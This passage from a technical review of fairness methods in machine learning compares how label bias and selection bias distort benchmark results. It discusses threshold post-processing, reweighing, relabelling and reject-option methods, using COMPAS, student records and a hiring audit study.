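| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 | minimum group size |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 | minimum group size |
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 | minimum group size |
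| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 | minimum group size |
| Student grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 | held-out thresholds |

In the first four cases, Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The COMPAS test set of 1,235 people included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one of these two groups always had the highest or lowest rate. Excluding them keeps such small groups from distorting the measurement, but it leaves the study with no reliable evidence on whether the thresholds treated those people fairly. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) proves a guarantee for post-processing whose margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

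The random forest failed because Narla chose the thresholds on the same records that trained the model. The forest had memorised those records, with a training accuracy of 100%, so its scores on them poorly predicted its scores for new people. Choosing the thresholds on separate records almost closed the gap. Cruz and Hardt used separate validation data throughout, which may be one reason they saw no such failures. However, for logistic regression and gradient boosting on the student and medical data, choosing thresholds on separate records gave smaller improvements than the original procedure.

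Disparity rose in three of the four nearly fair cases, but the increases were small: from 0.018 to 0.019, from 0.005 to 0.016 and from 0.009 to 0.031. All four results were well below 0.1, the limit that Narla treats as acceptable, and the cases come from only two datasets. The count of high-disparity cases includes the same law school data twice, because two of the eight evaluations use them. Counting those data once leaves 6 successes in 11 cases or 7 in 12, depending on which version one keeps.

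The increases may have come from the change in objective rather than from enforcing parity. The original models used the standard threshold of 0.5, while ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who default and people who repay. In the farm loan data, where about 5% of borrowers default, this raised the share that gradient boosting flagged as likely defaulters from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. Gaps between groups can be much larger at that rate than when a model flags about 2% of every group. Separating the two effects would require a baseline with thresholds set for balanced accuracy and no fairness limit, as unprocessing does for ordinary accuracy. Narla acknowledges that the study didn't include such a baseline.

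## Experiments in which the bias in the data is known

The experiments described so far judged accuracy by the labels in the dataset, and those labels may reflect past discrimination. If they do, a method that removes the discrimination will disagree with some of them and lose accuracy. To measure this effect, researchers need to know what the labels would have been without the bias, so they have simulated data, added bias to real data and collected second sets of labels.

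### Label bias and selection bias

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) starts from an imagined fair world and describes two processes that distort it. Label bias only makes some of the labels wrong, and selection bias only leaves some people out of the dataset. In both cases, the chance of an error or omission depends on a person's group and true label.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. In each group, 50 people have a strong CV and 50 a weak one, and 40 of those with strong CVs and 10 of those with weak CVs are suitable. Past managers wrongly judged half of the suitable women unsuitable, and the dataset records their judgements. Only 20 of the 50 women with strong CVs have a positive label, so a model trained for accuracy rejects all 50.

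| | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approve men with strong CVs only | 77.5% | 65% |
| Approve everyone with a strong CV | 72.5% | 80% |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the discriminatory model first, by five points, although it is 15 points worse at identifying suitable people.

Now suppose that all the labels are right, but half of the suitable women are missing from the data. That leaves 75 women. Of the 30 with strong CVs, 20 are suitable. An ordinary model still approves everyone with a strong CV, which is half of each group in the full applicant pool. In the dataset, it approves 50% of men but only 40% of women, so a benchmark would measure a gap of 0.10.

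The benchmark's error gives methods at some stages of intervention better scores than methods at others. A post-processing method set to exact parity on this dataset would also approve one in six women with weak CVs. Its fairness score would be perfect, but among all 200 applicants it would approve about 58% of women and 50% of men. Reweighing the training data would leave the decisions unchanged, and the benchmark would still show a gap of 0.10.

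Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this. If selection disproportionately removes positive cases from only one group, the fair model's average scores will still differ between the groups on the biased sample, however large the sample is. The only exception is when the features carry no information about the label in the affected group. They conclude that in-processing and post-processing methods that enforce parity on such a sample will not find the fair model, while pre-processing methods can avoid the problem, depending on how they change the data.

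### What each repair could undo

The two kinds of bias change a model's probabilities differently. Let p be the true probability that a person with given features is suitable. In each group,

label bias: recorded probability = (1 − u) × p + v × (1 − p)

selection bias: recorded odds = k × true odds

Here u is the share of true positives that the dataset records as negative, and v is the share of true negatives that it records as positive. The factor k is the share of positives that remain in the data divided by the share of negatives that remain. For the women in the example, u = 0.5 and v = 0 under label bias, and k = 0.5 under selection bias.

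Relabelling can undo label bias if it changes the right people's labels. Under selection bias every label is already correct, so relabelling adds errors.

Reweighing multiplies a group's odds by a constant, which is the right form of correction for selection bias. Favier and colleagues show that it recovers the true probabilities if the overall share of positive labels is the same in the dataset as in the fair world. In the example that share has fallen from 50% to 43%, so reweighing gives strong applicants of both sexes the same odds, but at 3 to 1 instead of the true 4 to 1. Under label bias, reweighing would leave the groups unequal, with a probability of 55% for women with strong CVs and 71% for equally strong men.

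Using a different threshold for each group could correct either kind of bias, provided the label bias isn't strong enough to reverse the order of people within a group. The employer would approve women above a recorded probability of 0.25 under label bias, or 0.33 under selection bias, instead of 0.5. But the employer has to know the kind and amount of bias, and many different biasing processes can produce the same dataset.

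The data can sometimes rule out an explanation. In a toy dataset from Favier and colleagues, 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have positive labels. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every level of education: 50% against 75% for master's degrees, for instance, and 67% against 100% for doctorates. Label bias against equally qualified women would explain this pattern. Label bias in a world with equal base rates would not, because the men's true rate would have to be 71% and the women's at most 41%. Giving women the men's rate at each level would produce 15 positive labels among the 37 women, or 41%, so a method that enforced demographic parity would do more than undo the bias. (Such tests assume that the bias doesn't depend on education or other features, and they need accurate probabilities for every combination of features.)

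### Simulated bias

In an early test of these ideas, *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) generated artificial data in which the true labels were independent of the group, then added increasing amounts of bias. It also added label bias to the COMPAS records, treating the recorded reoffending as true. The paper compared an ordinary classifier with reweighing and with a penalty on the squared gap in average scores, and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

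With label bias, the fair methods sometimes scored worse than the ordinary classifier on the biased labels, but they scored better on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the bias. The original COMPAS data were an exception because the groups' base rates differ in those data. Enforcing parity on them lowered performance on the true labels at first and improved it only once the added label bias was large.

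Selection bias made the ordinary classifier unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and the penalty overcompensated and made it unfair to the other group, as the theorem predicts for methods that enforce parity on a skewed sample. Calculating the penalty on unlabelled data from separate people kept the classifier close to parity. However, those people came from a population without selection bias, and a reviewer in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair "a critical limitation".

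In their own simulations, Favier and colleagues found that reweighing worked less well against selection bias than the algebra suggests it should. They had no theoretical explanation but suspected that their random forest responded weakly to weights. Adversarial debiasing followed the theory more closely. It performed best overall under label bias and did much worse under selection bias.

### Human predictions as biased labels

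In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) object that simulated bias is unlikely to reproduce the complexity of real prejudice. They started from existing records of school pupils, including whether each pupil passed an exam, and asked people to predict the grades from a limited description. They expected stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature to affect the predictions, and a pilot study confirmed a bias against boys. Each pupil therefore has a biased label from the predictions and a fairer one from the exam. They regard the exam result as fair because every pupil had a chance to show their ability, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets that chance.

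This dataset is SchoolPerformance, the one in ABCFair with two sets of labels. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the human predictions for its 856 pupils and scored them on both those predictions and the pupils' exam results. Fairer models were less accurate on the predictions, which is the familiar trade-off, but more accurate on the exam results. Methods with the better trade-offs on the biased predictions did worse on the exam results, so the usual evaluation would have ranked the wrong methods higher. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), the full paper on the dataset, also reports that some methods that do well in the usual evaluation don't necessarily do well on the fair labels.

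The small number of pupils and possible bias in the exam results limit this evidence. A test set of one fifth of the pupils would contain 171 people, so a difference of one percentage point would amount to fewer than two pupils. Defrance and colleagues averaged over five random splits, which reduces the noise but adds no new pupils. Exam results can also be biased, for example if some pupils had worse teaching, and Defrance and colleagues accept that "some bias likely persists" in them. The comparison still shows what happens when models are trained on guesses and tested on exam results, but it covers only label bias, since the same pupils appear under both sets of labels.

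### Four kinds of bias added to student records

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) also cover selection bias in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They took real student records in which the sexes had similar results, treated them as the fair world and added bias of known type and strength. One dataset covered 649 school pupils, and they also made a balanced version of it with 532 pupils and identical pass rates for boys and girls. The other came from the Open University's records of online students and covered 7,040 people on a science course and 7,632 on a social science course. Boys or men were the disadvantaged group throughout.

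For label bias, they lowered the disadvantaged group's marks before applying the pass mark:

biased mark = true mark − β × (half the range of marks) + random noise

If marks run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, β = 0.2 takes two points from every boy, so a boy with 11 would usually fail. They created selection bias by removing people from the data in three ways:

- random selection, which removes members of the disadvantaged group regardless of their marks
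- self-selection, which removes mostly low-scoring members of that group, as when less qualified women don't apply for jobs in fields dominated by men
- malicious selection, which removes successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group

They trained models at ten levels of each bias and scored them on both biased and fair test data. Label bias seriously damaged accuracy and fairness. Random selection had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller. The other two kinds of selection did little harm on the large datasets until the bias became extreme, because the models could still use the other features to predict who would pass. When the researchers removed the most informative features, the models relied more on sex and became less fair.

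Label bias in the test data distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not the gap in positive prediction rates, which doesn't depend on labels. Selection bias distorted every measure, though usually by less. Self-selection made models look fairer than they were, and malicious selection made them look less fair.

Legast and colleagues then tested eight methods, three in pre-processing and five in post-processing. Three of the eight are versions of Reject Option Classification with different target definitions. These are the results on fair test data, with random forests as the base model:

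| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | mostly helped | helped | helped |
| Massaging (relabelling) | fairer, mixed accuracy | overcorrected | overcorrected strongly |
| Removing sex from the features | mostly helped | helped | helped |
| Equalized odds post-processing | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| Calibrated equalized odds | no help or harm | harm | no help or harm |
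| Reject option, demographic parity | best at moderate and high bias | overcorrected | harm |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | fairness kept or improved | varied | harm |
| Reject option, average odds | similar to equal opportunity | similar to equal opportunity | harm |

The ranking of methods depended on both the bias in the training data and the labels in the test data. With label bias in the science course, the reject-option methods for demographic parity and equal opportunity were the best two on fair test data but looked poor on biased test data. Massaging, removing the sex attribute and equalized odds post-processing looked good on biased test data but lost a lot of accuracy on fair test data. With malicious selection in the same course, reweighing improved accuracy and fairness on fair test data, but on biased test data accuracy fell and fairness did not improve.

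Under self-selection, removing low-scoring boys makes the remaining boys look unusually successful. Massaging and the reject-option methods do damage here because they can only change labels in the boys' favour, which widens a gap that already favours boys. Reweighing can shift weight in either direction. Its success with random forests in this experiment also casts doubt on Favier and colleagues' guess about why it failed in their simulations, although the two studies generated their data and bias differently.

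Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and fairness on fair test data. Several methods improved accuracy and all the fairness measures together, including demographic parity and equalized odds. This is partly because the starting data had nearly equal base rates, so a perfectly accurate model would nearly satisfy both definitions. The joint improvement isn't automatic, though, because a method can also reach parity by making random decisions. The trade-off can return in a population whose true base rates differ, as in the COMPAS test by Wick and colleagues.

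Some methods may also correct the added bias better than they would correct real bias. Subtracting marks changes the labels of people just above the pass mark, and massaging and the reject-option methods also act on borderline cases. These methods would have more trouble correcting prejudice that affected strong candidates as often as borderline ones. Removing the sex feature worked well because sex was almost unrelated to success in the original data, and Legast and colleagues expect it to work less well when other features reveal the group. They left out in-processing methods, arguing that these can favour the wrong individuals within a group, so we can't use the study to rank all three stages.

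### An audit of real hiring decisions

Audit studies measure real discrimination, so researchers don't have to add any to the data. They send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for one characteristic, so a systematic difference in responses is evidence of discrimination. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses a study that sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers invited 19% of applicants aged about 30 to an interview, and 14% of middle-aged and older applicants.

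Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these invitations. They then tried a common pre-processing repair, deleting uninvited older applicants from the training data until both age groups had equal invitation rates. They scored the result by comparing the age groups' false positive rates.

On the employers' recorded decisions, the repair seemed to have slightly overcorrected. The random forest's false positive rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for younger applicants than for older ones. The researchers then corrected the test labels. Because the CVs were comparable by design, both age groups should have been invited at the same rate, so the researchers changed the labels they judged most likely to reflect age discrimination until the rates matched. On the corrected labels, the same random forest's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants, and a neural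 network's was 9.5 points higher. The "absolute ≈ 10% disparity" in the paper's abstract is therefore the neural network's gap in false positive rates, not a gap in invitation rates.

The theory of label and selection bias explains why the repair fell short. Deleting records is a remedy for selection bias, but the random assignment of ages had largely excluded it. The employers' decisions contained label bias, and equalising the rates left the wrong labels in place. When the researchers also corrected the training labels, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points and AUROC fell by about one point.

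They also removed some CVs to create selection bias, so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. The neural network trained on resampled data then favoured older applicants by 11 points on the recorded labels and younger applicants by 27 points on the corrected ones.

The size of these gaps depends on which labels the researchers corrected, and one step of their procedure is doubtful. For each CV, they estimated how much being younger would raise the chance of an invitation. Older applicants who lost an invitation because of their age should have a large estimated effect, but the published algorithm gives invitations to those with the smallest effects. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, it corrected the labels of the wrong older applicants, and the remaining disparity could be larger or smaller than reported.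 The classifiers also predicted invitations only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.59 before any repair, and the study covers only one form of discrimination in one dataset.
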